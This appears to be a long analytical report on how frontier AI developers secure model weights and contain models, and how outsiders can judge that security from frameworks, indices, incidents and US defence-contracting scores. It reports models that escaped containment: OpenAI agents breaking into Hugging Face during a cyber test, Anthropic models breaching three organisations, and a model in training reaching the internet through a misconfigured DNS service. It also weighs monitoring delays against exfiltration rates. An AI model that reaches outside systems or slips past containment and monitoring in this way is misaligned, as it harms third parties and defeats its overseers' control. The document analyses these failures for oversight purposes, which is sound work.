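OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two thresholds, High and Critical, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High in any of them must have security controls during development. For self-improvement, where High means a model as useful to each researcher as a good mid-career engineer, these controls are the only safeguard the framework requires.

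OpenAI says that its security controls should protect against "external and internal adversaries", which includes more insiders than Anthropic's standard does but sets no level of attacker skill or resources that the company must be able to resist. It lists practices under six headings: threat modelling, layered defences, access management, secure development, operations, and auditing. An assessor could test some of them directly, such as the requirements that staff use multifactor login and managed devices, that several people approve changes to critical infrastructure, and that someone be on call at all hours. Others are harder to fail, such as an instruction to "embrace Zero Trust principles". Access to the most capable models "must be strictly limited" and "may require additional approvals", so the 2025 text does not firmly require two-person approval for access to weights.

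OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written to satisfy California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice, is more definite. OpenAI lists multi-party approval among the access controls on its weights, along with multifactor login and detailed logs. It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit. RAND's SL4 benchmark also includes encryption while a server is using the weights, which OpenAI does not list. OpenAI limits how fast authorised staff can query model parameters through internal interfaces, screens employees and contractors, and runs models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) that restrict outgoing connections by default.

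These protections apply to "unreleased model weights". The phrase probably means weights that OpenAI has not published for download, which would include those of the models behind ChatGPT, but it could mean only the weights of models that have not yet launched. OpenAI could clarify which it means by adding a sentence.

OpenAI promises regular checks by third-party auditors and says it will publicly summarise the main findings. The auditors test compliance with general security standards and robustness against the threats OpenAI has identified. OpenAI offers penetration tests, red-teaming (simulated attacks by a friendly team) and security certificates as evidence, but gives no results from them in the framework.

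The 2025 framework also sets out when OpenAI may lower its requirements. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own safeguards if it judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and publicly acknowledges the change. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim. These conditions are much more specific than a general right to revise, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends a course of action, OpenAI's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

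### The Critical level and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's 2025 rule for Critical models was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. At the time, OpenAI had no such standard or model, and it expected to update its framework before building a Critical model.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. A model reaches that level if, for instance, it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human help. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had begun to tighten security during Astra's development by isolating test environments, restricting network access and strengthening the protection and encryption of weights.

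In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing research-cluster workloads that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each one before allowing it to resume. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also isolated untrusted code more strongly, reduced accounts' permanent permissions, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and worked to improve how it collects and monitors security logs.

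This list is more informative than most statements of good practice because each repair reveals an earlier weakness. Some accounts had more permanent access than OpenAI now thinks they should, and its security logs needed improvement. OpenAI was also unusually clear about scope. Some Astra training and testing met the new standards, while a significant number of workloads stayed paused until engineers moved them to upgraded environments.

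OpenAI also set time limits for its monitoring of models that use tools. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The whole process could therefore take an hour, which is enough time to move 450 gigabytes at one gigabit per second, or nearly half of a one-terabyte model. At ten megabits per second, less than half a per cent of the model could be moved in that time. The time limits protect weights only if outgoing data is also limited, and OpenAI has not published a figure for such a limit.

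On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as the company's first Critical model. It said the safeguards had to cover two routes to severe harm: misuse by malicious people and unauthorised actions by the model itself. It did not name theft of the weights, although a thief would escape OpenAI's account monitoring and filters and could try to train away the model's refusals.

Most of the published evidence concerns Astra's behaviour. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI planted tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56 per cent of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. This second result suggests that Astra is less likely to act as a hostile insider,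 but it doesn't show what would happen if a person broke in.

*Path to Astra* does not describe OpenAI's new security requirements in enough detail for an outsider to decide whether the company kept its promise to halt. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release, and it held back larger runs for longer. It continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls before making a final decision about the model's level. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical designation, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September. OpenAI says that the new safety and security requirements were in place before the restart. If those requirements count as the Critical standard, it may have kept its promise.

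Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

### OpenAI's November account

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers models from research through internal use to public release. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarises OpenAI's main security claims in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Training environments for frontier models will have no connection to the live internet. Several layers separate them from other systems, including sandboxes with few permissions, virtual machines, and network and cloud boundaries. A "Control Room" can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built this control into the systems that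 run its models, so research teams don't have to provide their own off switch.

The 35 seconds are counted from when someone gives the order to stop, so if detection and review take up to an hour, they account for nearly all of the delay. OpenAI also disclosed a failure of isolation. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access by exploiting a misconfigured DNS service, which translates internet names into addresses. OpenAI had described its tighter network restrictions about a month earlier.

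OpenAI's promise of no live internet access covers only training. Once the company deploys a model internally, employees can give it access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment (its tendency to act as intended), system-level safeguards and real-time monitoring. An AI agent with access to internal code may be much closer to the weights than one in a training sandbox, so readers can infer little about its security from the claim about training environments. OpenAI has given four outside assessors access to its internal systems, but according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their first projects concern alignment and monitoring.

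### Seven companies compared

Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon also published safety frameworks in 2025. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale most directly and recommends higher levels for more capable models. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework describe the attackers instead. Meta's Frontier AI Framework relies on limiting access to small teams, and Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework draws heavily on the security of its cloud business. The table gives the terms of the 2025 versions. The companies may have revised them since, as Anthropic and OpenAI did theirs.

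| Company and documents | Level or attackers named | Controls, evidence and outside checks | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ASL-3 report (2025), policy 3.4 and roadmap (2026) | ASL-3: criminals, corporate spies, untargeted state attacks and basic insiders. Excludes targeted state attacks and insiders who can reach the weights | Two-person approval, bandwidth limits, approved software; staffing figure, certificates and unpublished audits; outside review of Risk Reports in some cases | Future goals are not hard commitments; promises to delay development depend on competitors |
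| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework (2025), Frontier Governance Framework and Astra posts (2026) | High and Critical capability; "external and internal adversaries", with no class of attacker | Multi-party approval, encryption in storage and transit, sandboxes; certificates, penetration tests and third-party audits | May lower safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system with weaker ones, subject to four tests |
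| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | RAND SL2 to SL4, rising with capability | Controls in line with the RAND level | Adoption may depend on whether other developers do the same |
| Meta (February 2025) | Hacking and theft in general | Access for a core team, or for a few experts at the critical level | At the critical level, as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable |
| xAI (August 2025) | Motivated non-state attackers | General information security; measures against distillation | The claim stops short of state attackers |
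| Microsoft (February 2025) | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, for high-risk models | Restricted access to weights, layered defences, security red-teaming | Measures for critical-risk models need further development |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Unauthorised access to weights or safeguards | Cloud security, including isolated computing and encryption | Safeguards due before deployment, once a model crosses a critical threshold |

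The entries in the second column are hard to rank. Microsoft's standard lists insiders without Anthropic's exclusion, but this could reflect looser wording rather than a stronger defence. A company that defines its exclusions carefully can look worse than one that leaves them vague. xAI uses the boldest wording, saying its standards are already sufficient against non-state attackers, while Google DeepMind recommends a security level for models that reach a given capability. A bold claim deserves more weight than a cautious one only if attack tests support it.

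Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all make some of their security depend on what competitors do. This is easier to justify for pausing development than for protecting weights, because a developer that pauses alone may lose its influence over the field. Protecting its weights still makes its own model harder to steal even if competitors don't protect theirs, although the public benefits less if thieves can steal a similar model elsewhere.

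### What kinds of statement they make

These documents contain many promises of varying strength. Anthropic's "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections" is fairly strong, because the company has published a description of those protections and an outsider could point to a control that had been removed. But it is weaker than it looks, since Anthropic reserves the right to change the specifics as long as the protections as a whole remain equally robust, which is a matter of judgement. OpenAI's requirement that access be "strictly limited" is weaker still, because no particular number of authorised employees would clearly break it.

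Anthropic's statement that permission to access its model weights times out automatically is a claim about design. A reviewer could read the code to check how long permission lasts and who can extend it. Anthropic also says, "We have implemented preliminary egress bandwidth controls." This describes an installed control, though "preliminary" suggests it may be limited. OpenAI's statement that encryption and multi-party approval protect its weights also describes installed controls, but it doesn't include a date or a list of systems.

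Developers rarely claim that a control worked over a period of time. The closest is OpenAI's statement that "independent assessments validate effectiveness", which doesn't specify the period, the systems or the exceptions. A useful claim would include counts. In a hypothetical example, a company might report that staff made 4,000 requests for access to model weights in six months, that two people approved each request, and that it investigated all three emergency overrides. Anthropic's staffing figure is a real measurement, but of effort on one date.

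Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI bases its case for its security on a claim that nobody has stolen its weights. This is sensible because theft is hard to detect. OpenAI believes, based on later testing, that its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. That may be true, but it also implies that those safeguards were not protecting the environment where the attack began.

### Withholding detail and revising standards

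Anthropic says it redacts its public roadmap mainly to protect intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its current defences. OpenAI also allows itself to redact or summarise what it publishes for intellectual property or safety reasons. The two reasons deserve different treatment because hiding an alarm threshold protects the public as well as the company, while hiding a training method mainly protects the company's lead. Since July 2026, Anthropic's policy has required it to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report, and Anthropic aims to add a brief justification. Readers can then tell the two kinds of redaction apart if the justifications are specific.

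There is also a good case for revising standards. Anthropic found that fixed lists of controls for future models were "overly rigid", and it now prefers to specify which attackers a developer should address and how strong the developer's argument should be. Its own history partly supports this. Bandwidth limits were not on its October 2024 list, and a company that treated that list as complete might never have built them. If Anthropic had been committed to isolated networks, it would now have to spend heavily on something it doubts can work in time.

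Critics reply that a standard is a weak constraint if the company that wrote it can change it, especially when meeting it becomes expensive. The timing of several changes gives this view some support. Anthropic widened its exclusion of insiders in the month that the standard took effect. Since February 2026, it has also twice revised its threshold for automated research, in April and July. That threshold determines when an outside review becomes mandatory. Under the July wording, a model that dramatically sped up AI research would not meet the threshold if other factors slowed research enough to keep overall progress steady. Anthropic says the threshold should capture runaway acceleration. That explanation is coherent, but the change also makes a mandatory review less likely. OpenAI began to rewrite its framework just as a model approached the framework's highest level.

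None of this shows that the companies changed their standards to avoid having to meet them. They announced the changes, and Anthropic publishes old versions, some with the edits marked, so anyone can see what it removed. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, with reasons, within 30 days. Publishing changes makes it harder for a company to weaken a standard unnoticed, but it does not give outsiders the power to stop the company from doing so. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions on the Preparedness Framework, though its board can reverse them.

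A developer could make firmer commitments while remaining free to revise its standards. It could apply the old standard to any model already in training, or wait to relax a standard until an outside reviewer had published an opinion on the change. Either rule would have made a difference in May 2025, when Anthropic introduced a new exclusion and released the model it applied to within weeks of each other.

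## What outsiders can check from documents and incidents

People who cannot inspect a developer's systems must judge its security mainly from the documents it publishes and the failures that become public. Several groups have used the documents to grade companies or estimate their security levels, but the results depend heavily on how much each company chooses to publish. Whether a failure becomes public depends on who notices it and whether they report it.

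### How an index produces a grade

An index scores companies against the same list of questions, so readers can compare them without reading hundreds of pages. Its makers decide which practices to ask about, what counts as evidence, who judges it and how much weight each answer gets. Any of these choices can change the ranking.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI, grades nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its staff chose 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. They collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, test results and news reports. They also sent each company a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

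Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The institute set no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer could treat a missing audit as decisive while another largely ignored it. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain and then averaged the domain grades. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers behind a C agreed or were split between B and D.

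The letter grades also make small differences in score look larger. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table of results but a C+ in the accompanying text. Meta received a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

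### What the index covers on security

None of the six domains is devoted to security. The protection of model weights comes up mainly under "risk treatment", one of four indicators in the safety frameworks domain. That indicator also covers safeguards for released models and continuous monitoring. If reviewers counted the four indicators equally, risk treatment would make up about 4 per cent of the overall grade, and weight security would be only part of that. A company could therefore greatly improve the protection of its weights without changing its letter grade.

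The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess what companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Instead, it looks at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks their models create. It also cannot independently verify company claims, so it must assume that official reports are truthful.

The index's findings on security are therefore mostly about what companies say they will do. Five of the nine have published safety frameworks. Reviewers praised Google DeepMind for linking its thresholds to RAND's security levels. The company recommends at least SL2 in the April 2026 version of its framework for models that cross its thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. It recommends SL3 for models that could accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. But Google DeepMind adopts only the goals and principles of RAND's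 levels, not the benchmarks. An assessor would have to judge whether the company's own measures would stop the attackers each level is meant to stop, and couldn't check compliance by working through RAND's lists of measures.

The other four companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, have not published a framework. Reviewers still gave some credit for signing general commitments. The Chinese commitments call for encryption and access controls on operational data, and the Seoul commitments that Mistral signed call for robust security controls on unreleased weights.

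### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines weight security more directly. The researchers assessed the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments by July 2024, dividing the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that used the commitments' own wording. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it met the indicator; leaks, news reports and outside analysis did not count. The researchers stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024.

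Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people who each awarded points at random 53 per cent of the time, the average score in the study, would agree on about half. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

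Three of the indicators concern weights. A company had to describe security designed specifically to protect them, because general good practice in cybersecurity did not count. It also had to have a programme for detecting insider threats to its models, and to limit access to weights to staff whose jobs required it. Six companies received points:

| Company | Security specific to weights | Insider-threat programme | Access limited by job |
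|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Google | No | No | Yes |
| Palantir | By default | By default | By default |

Wang and colleagues report an average of 17 per cent for weight security in their abstract but 22.9 per cent in their results. The difference comes from Palantir, which they gave all three points by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. Elsewhere they list it among 11 companies that scored zero. With Palantir's points included, the companies received 11 out of a possible 48, or 22.9 per cent. The total falls to 8, or 16.7 per cent, if those points are removed. The lower figure better measures disclosure, since Palantir received its points without publishing anything about weights.

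Companies could earn a point with little evidence. Anthropic got credit for an insider-threat programme because its 2023 policy indicated that one existed. It got none for limiting access, because the policy described access management without specifying that it applied to weights. OpenAI earned that point by describing an internal service that manages access to sensitive resources, including weights. The points did not depend on how many people had access or whether the controls worked.

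Some of the zeros are hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues judged each company by its flagship model. Meta's was Llama 3.3, and the company had already published its weights. The commitment could still apply to Meta's unreleased models, but the zero doesn't mean that Meta had left a secret model unprotected. The researchers themselves criticise the White House for asking companies with very different businesses to make the same promises.

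### Companies that are secure but silent

To earn a point in this study, a company must have a control and describe it publicly. Suppose that 80 per cent of companies have an insider-threat programme and a quarter of those mention it. Only 20 per cent of all companies would earn the point, and three-quarters of those that scored zero would still have a programme. Scores could also be too high, because a company with a well-written security page but poorly enforced controls could get full marks.

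Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may be keeping their promises without saying so, since most of the commitments did not require them to publish evidence. The researchers still argue that most companies could probably disclose more without harm, because at least one company met each indicator on weight security. This argument is convincing for basic facts, such as whether an insider-threat programme exists, but less so for details that would show how well the programme works, because attackers could also use them.

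The Future of Life Institute rewards disclosure even more directly, because one of its indicators is whether a company completed its survey. xAI did not complete it, for the first time since the first edition, and fell from fourth place to seventh. Reviewers also criticised xAI for serious harms caused by its products, so the missing survey cannot explain the whole drop. The domain that includes the survey indicator also has one for endorsing a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, which is unrelated to the security of a company's weights.

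A low grade is still useful to a customer or regulator, who can ask the company for the missing evidence in private. It does not mean that the company's security is poor.

### Outside estimates of security levels

Some specialists have estimated how companies would score on RAND's scale. In *Security*, a talk given on 30 May 2025, Thiergart (2025) put most frontier developers at the end of SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4, while others were much lower. She added that this was "not publicly stated anywhere".

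Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which had about 40 members from across the industry at the time, so she has contact with people who know these systems. Her estimate deserves more weight than a guess based on company websites. But she did not publish the evidence behind it or give a level for each company. Elsewhere in the talk, she described her figures on companies' staff as informal and based on her dealings with the companies, and her security estimate probably has a similar basis. Her work could also bias her in either direction. The task force exists because its members think current security is inadequate, but it depends on the companies' cooperation.

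*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, puts the security of frontier companies at broadly SL3. It relies more on published documents, such as Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, which describes a control that allows only approved programs to run. RAND lists this control at SL4. The report also describes limits on outgoing data, but Anthropic enforces them through its network, while SL4 requires hardware limits. The essay finds some evidence of similar steps at OpenAI, though less detail is public.

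"Broadly SL3" is a loose description because Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes some insiders that SL3 covers. The essay also calls several failures at Anthropic signs of "a low baseline security posture", which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of SL3.

Different people made the two estimates from different evidence, so comparing them can't measure progress between 2025 and 2026. Neither estimate is an audit, and another assessor could not repeat either one to check the result. Thiergart may have had non-public information, but she did not define which systems or period her estimate covered. The essay applies a published scale, but mainly to what companies say about themselves.

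### Information taken from OpenAI in 2023

Unlike documents, incidents show what happened when a person or a model got past a control, but they are evidence only about the control that failed. Theft of weights, unauthorised use of a model and escape from a test environment are different failures, and none of the incidents discussed here is a known theft of weights.

In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. The public learned of this from the press in 2024. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions the intrusion but does not record who first noticed it or what OpenAI changed afterwards.

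The intrusion doesn't show that OpenAI broke its July 2023 promise to the White House to invest in protecting unreleased weights, because the hacker reportedly took know-how, not weights.

Because disclosure was delayed, anyone who assessed OpenAI from its public documents before the press report would have missed the intrusion. Wang and colleagues would have missed it even afterwards, because they excluded news reports. OpenAI came first in their study, with an overall score of 83.3 per cent.

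### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released it only to a limited number of companies. According to VPNCentral's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic's restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*, the company said it restricted access because people could misuse the model's cybersecurity capabilities. A small group from a private online forum reportedly gained access through a contractor on the day of the announcement.

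Bloomberg revealed this two weeks later, on 21 April. It relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter, according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic responded that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access", which suggests, but doesn't prove, that it may have first heard of the problem from journalists.

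According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had no evidence that its core systems were affected or that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment. That is reassuring only if Anthropic could detect such access, and the group had reportedly been using the model regularly for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story. By then, Anthropic had opened an investigation but had not stopped the use.

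The reports describe unauthorised use of a running model, Mythos Preview, reportedly not for cyberattacks. They do not describe anyone copying its weights, and Anthropic could still cut off the users' access. The incident is therefore strong evidence against the claim that Anthropic controlled who could use the model, but only weak evidence about how well it protected the weights.

The contractor in this case reportedly did evaluation work for Anthropic, which makes it more important to know how Anthropic checks its partners' security. Outside testing can give the public better evidence about a model, but each additional tester is another person whose access someone can misuse.

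Anthropic also had two accidental disclosures in March 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. A misconfigured content management system made information about Mythos Preview public early, and later that month Anthropic mistakenly exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Both incidents are evidence of weak controls over what the company publishes, but neither involved theft of weights or unauthorised use of a model.

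### Models that got out of their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed failures in which the models themselves did something that the companies had not authorised.

OpenAI's own staff made the first disclosure. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes failures during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI's earlier tests had missed them. The company paused access, created new tests, began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access. The Future of Life Institute had already identified a related weakness. OpenAI had told the institute that outside testing of a model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

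The attack on Hugging Face was more serious. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had called for layered defences and access controls around its more capable models. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* begins its account with that disclosure. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

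The Peak reported that OpenAI had switched off safety guardrails for the test and told the models to pursue advanced exploitation. These choices help explain why the models attacked something, but not why they could reach a real company. Testers who remove a model's guardrails depend on the test environment to contain it, so the incident was mainly a failure of containment.

According to The Peak, OpenAI's first account mentioned two models. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation, which reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The two accounts are compatible because a company can run many agents on the same model, but the first gave readers little idea of the scale. OpenAI later paused many of its research workloads and moved them to more isolated environments.

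Anthropic's disclosure followed on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, that three Anthropic models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The earliest of these evaluations took place in April, about three months before the public heard about them. In such tests, models should attack only simulated targets or targets whose owners have agreed. Anthropic said in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

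In these cases, models reached outside systems from within a test. Restrictions on outgoing connections protect against this and against weights being copied out. If a test environment can reach the internet when its operators believe it cannot, the company needs new evidence for any claim that weights stored there could not be copied out. These cases don't show that weights left the company or were easy to steal.

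### Why few known thefts are weak evidence

A theft of weights becomes public only if somebody detects it and somebody then reveals it. A lack of public reports is therefore weaker evidence that no theft occurred than a lack of thefts in the company's internal records, since the company may have detected a theft that nobody revealed.

Let *p* be the chance, before looking at the record, that a theft has happened, *d* the chance that the company would detect it, and *r* the chance that a detected theft would become public. If nobody has reported a theft, the chance that one has happened is

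p(1 − dr) / (1 − pdr)

In the earlier illustration, *p* is 10 per cent and *d* is 90 per cent, so a company with a clean internal record can lower its estimate to about 1 per cent. If only one detected theft in four becomes public, outsiders can lower theirs only to about 8 per cent. Better monitoring would help outsiders little unless the company also reported what it found.

The known incidents also overrepresent the failures that are easiest to discover from outside. Hugging Face could see an attack on its own systems and had good reason to warn its users, and the people using Mythos Preview were willing to demonstrate it to a reporter. The theft of weights by a capable state may be the hardest failure to discover. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so there may be no outside victim to notice, and a foreign intelligence service would not offer journalists a demonstration.

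### Why a more open company can look worse

A company that monitors its systems carefully and honestly reports the failures it finds will have a longer public list of incidents than an equally secure company that does not. Suppose Company A has five incidents, finds four and reports all four, while Company B has 20, finds five and reports one. A reader who counts reports would conclude that Company B is safer, even though it had four times as many incidents.

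Publishing plans also exposes a company to criticism. *Closing the AI Security Gap* praises Anthropic for setting out future security improvements in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, but also uses the roadmap to show how far the company's current security falls short of its goals. A company that published no goals would have avoided this criticism.

Document-based scores have the opposite bias. Wang and colleagues' method gives a company points for describing its controls, while counting incidents penalises it for describing its failures. In the Future of Life Institute's grading, publicly reported incidents can lower a company's grade for current harms, but a good record of reporting incidents can raise its grade for information sharing. Because the institute sets no fixed weights and keeps individual grades confidential, a company cannot predict whether being candid will help or hurt its overall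 result.

Readers can partly correct for this by checking who found each failure and how long it went unnoticed, which are better evidence of the quality of a company's monitoring than the number of incidents. OpenAI's staff caught the problems with its long-running model themselves, but OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The number of tests the company searched for similar failures also matters, because three breaches in 100 tests would be much worse than three in 100,000.

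## Self-scored security in US defence contracting

Frontier developers describe their security in their own words, but US defence contractors have to report theirs as a number calculated by a Defense Department rule. In a few cases an outsider later examined the same company, so the public can see how much its reported and actual security differed.

### From a contract clause to a database

The rules protect controlled unclassified information (CUI), material such as technical drawings that is not secret but still needs safeguarding. A standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires a contractor that keeps CUI on its own systems to meet the 110 security requirements in NIST SP 800-171. The contractor must include the same clause in any subcontract that involves handling CUI.

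The contractor writes a system security plan describing where its systems begin and end and how it meets each requirement. It then scores itself against the plan and posts the result in a government database, the Supplier Performance Risk System. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *NIST Requirement Notice* requires a score no more than three years old for every new award, and attaches the Defense Department's June 2020 scoring method.

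The department rates its confidence in a self-assessment as "Low", simply because the contractor generated the score. For a medium-confidence score, trained government staff check the design by reading the security plan and looking for descriptions that don't satisfy a requirement. For a high-confidence score, they also examine evidence, such as recent scan results, and watch demonstrations, preferably on site. This mainly checks installed controls and doesn't require access to the contractor's network.

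### Counting down from 110

A contractor that meets every requirement scores 110. For each unmet requirement, it subtracts 5 points if the gap could lead to serious exploitation of the network or theft of CUI, 3 if the effect is confined, and 1 if it is limited or indirect. The lowest possible score is 110 minus the sum of all the weights.

| Points lost if unmet | Number of requirements | Largest possible loss |
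|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | 210 |
| 3 or 5, depending on how much is in place | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 14 | 42 |
| 1 | 51 | 51 |
| None, but nobody can score a system without it | 1 (the security plan) | 0 |
| **Total** | **110** | **313** |

The minimum is therefore 110 − 313 = −203.

Take an imaginary manufacturer that uses multifactor login only for administrators and remote users (3 points), does not control USB drives (5), leaves CUI unencrypted on phones (3) and lets staff reuse old account names too soon (1). Its score is

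110 − 3 − 5 − 3 − 1 = 98

A plan to fix the USB problem next month would not change the result, because the department gives no credit for planned work. It gives credit for partial work only on multifactor login and encryption.

A contractor with uncontrolled USB drives can still score 98, though the department warns that such drives could allow "massive exfiltration" of CUI. A contractor that meets every requirement except limiting access to authorised users would score 105, the same as one with five trivial gaps, even though the department considers the other access controls ineffective without that one. RAND's 38 attack vectors, discussed earlier, raise the same problem with totals. Weighting the controls reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

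Two honest contractors with identical systems could also report different scores. A requirement with a "temporary deficiency" counts as implemented if the contractor has a proper plan to correct it, and the department's only time limit is that the correction happen within a reasonable time. Permanent exceptions for unusual equipment also count as implemented if the security plan describes them. In a self-assessment, someone working for the contractor decides whether, for example, an unfinished login system is a temporary deficiency or an unmet requirement.

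### What inspectors found in 2019

Before the department introduced the scores, contractors promised to implement the requirements and judged their own compliance. In June 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked the department's inspector general to find out whether contractors were protecting CUI. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) describes visits to ten contractors.

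The auditors started from a list of 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. They asked contracting offices which contracts involved CUI on the contractors' own networks, shuffled the answers, and took the first contractor listed under each part of the department. This gave them 26 contractors, or 24 according to the appendix on sampling. They dropped 17 of the 26 because the contract had expired, it involved no CUI, or the CUI was on government equipment. They then added one contractor from an earlier audit, for a total of ten. One of the ten turned out to use government equipment, and the auditors discuss only a security incident there, so their findings on controls cover the other nine.

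All nine companies had weaknesses. Seven did not enforce strong passwords. Six were slow to fix vulnerabilities, and six did not protect CUI on removable media. Three gave users more access than their duties required. Three did not generate proper reports of system activity or review their networks for unusual behaviour, and they would have had trouble proving who had opened which files. The auditors' summary lists seven companies without full multifactor login, but the detailed text lists all nine.

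Some of these counts combine breaches of contract with failures to meet a stricter standard that the auditors preferred. The auditors reported that eight companies had weak rules for locking accounts, but acknowledged that one company, which locked accounts after 20 minutes of inactivity or five failed logins, met NIST's requirement. Failure to use multifactor login is a clearer breach because SP 800-171 requires it. One company's administrator said multifactor login was a financial hardship for small businesses and not standard among them. Another company thought it didn't need multifactor login because its building was guarded. Neither explanation suggests deliberate concealment, but both companies had accepted the requirement and then followed their own opinion of what was needed.

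The failure of all nine contractors does not establish a failure rate for the industry. Even if the nine had been a simple random sample, the result would be consistent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with up to 28 per cent of contractors being free of such weaknesses, since 0.72^9 ≈ 0.05. The sample was not simple random, because the auditors drew from a shuffled list of contracts, which made companies with many contracts more likely to be chosen. The nine contractors from the original selection held 3,374 contracts, about 375 each, while the average on the full list was about four. Taking one company per part of the department also gave a small agency as much weight as the Army. The findings might therefore overstate or understate how common such weaknesses are among the thousands of small firms.

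The auditors dropped 17 companies, about two-thirds of the selections, as unsuitable, although the department's own offices had put those contracts on the list. The auditors concluded that the department did not know how much of its information contractors held. Without knowing which contractors to visit, the department could hardly have checked their security.

### MORSECORP's two scores

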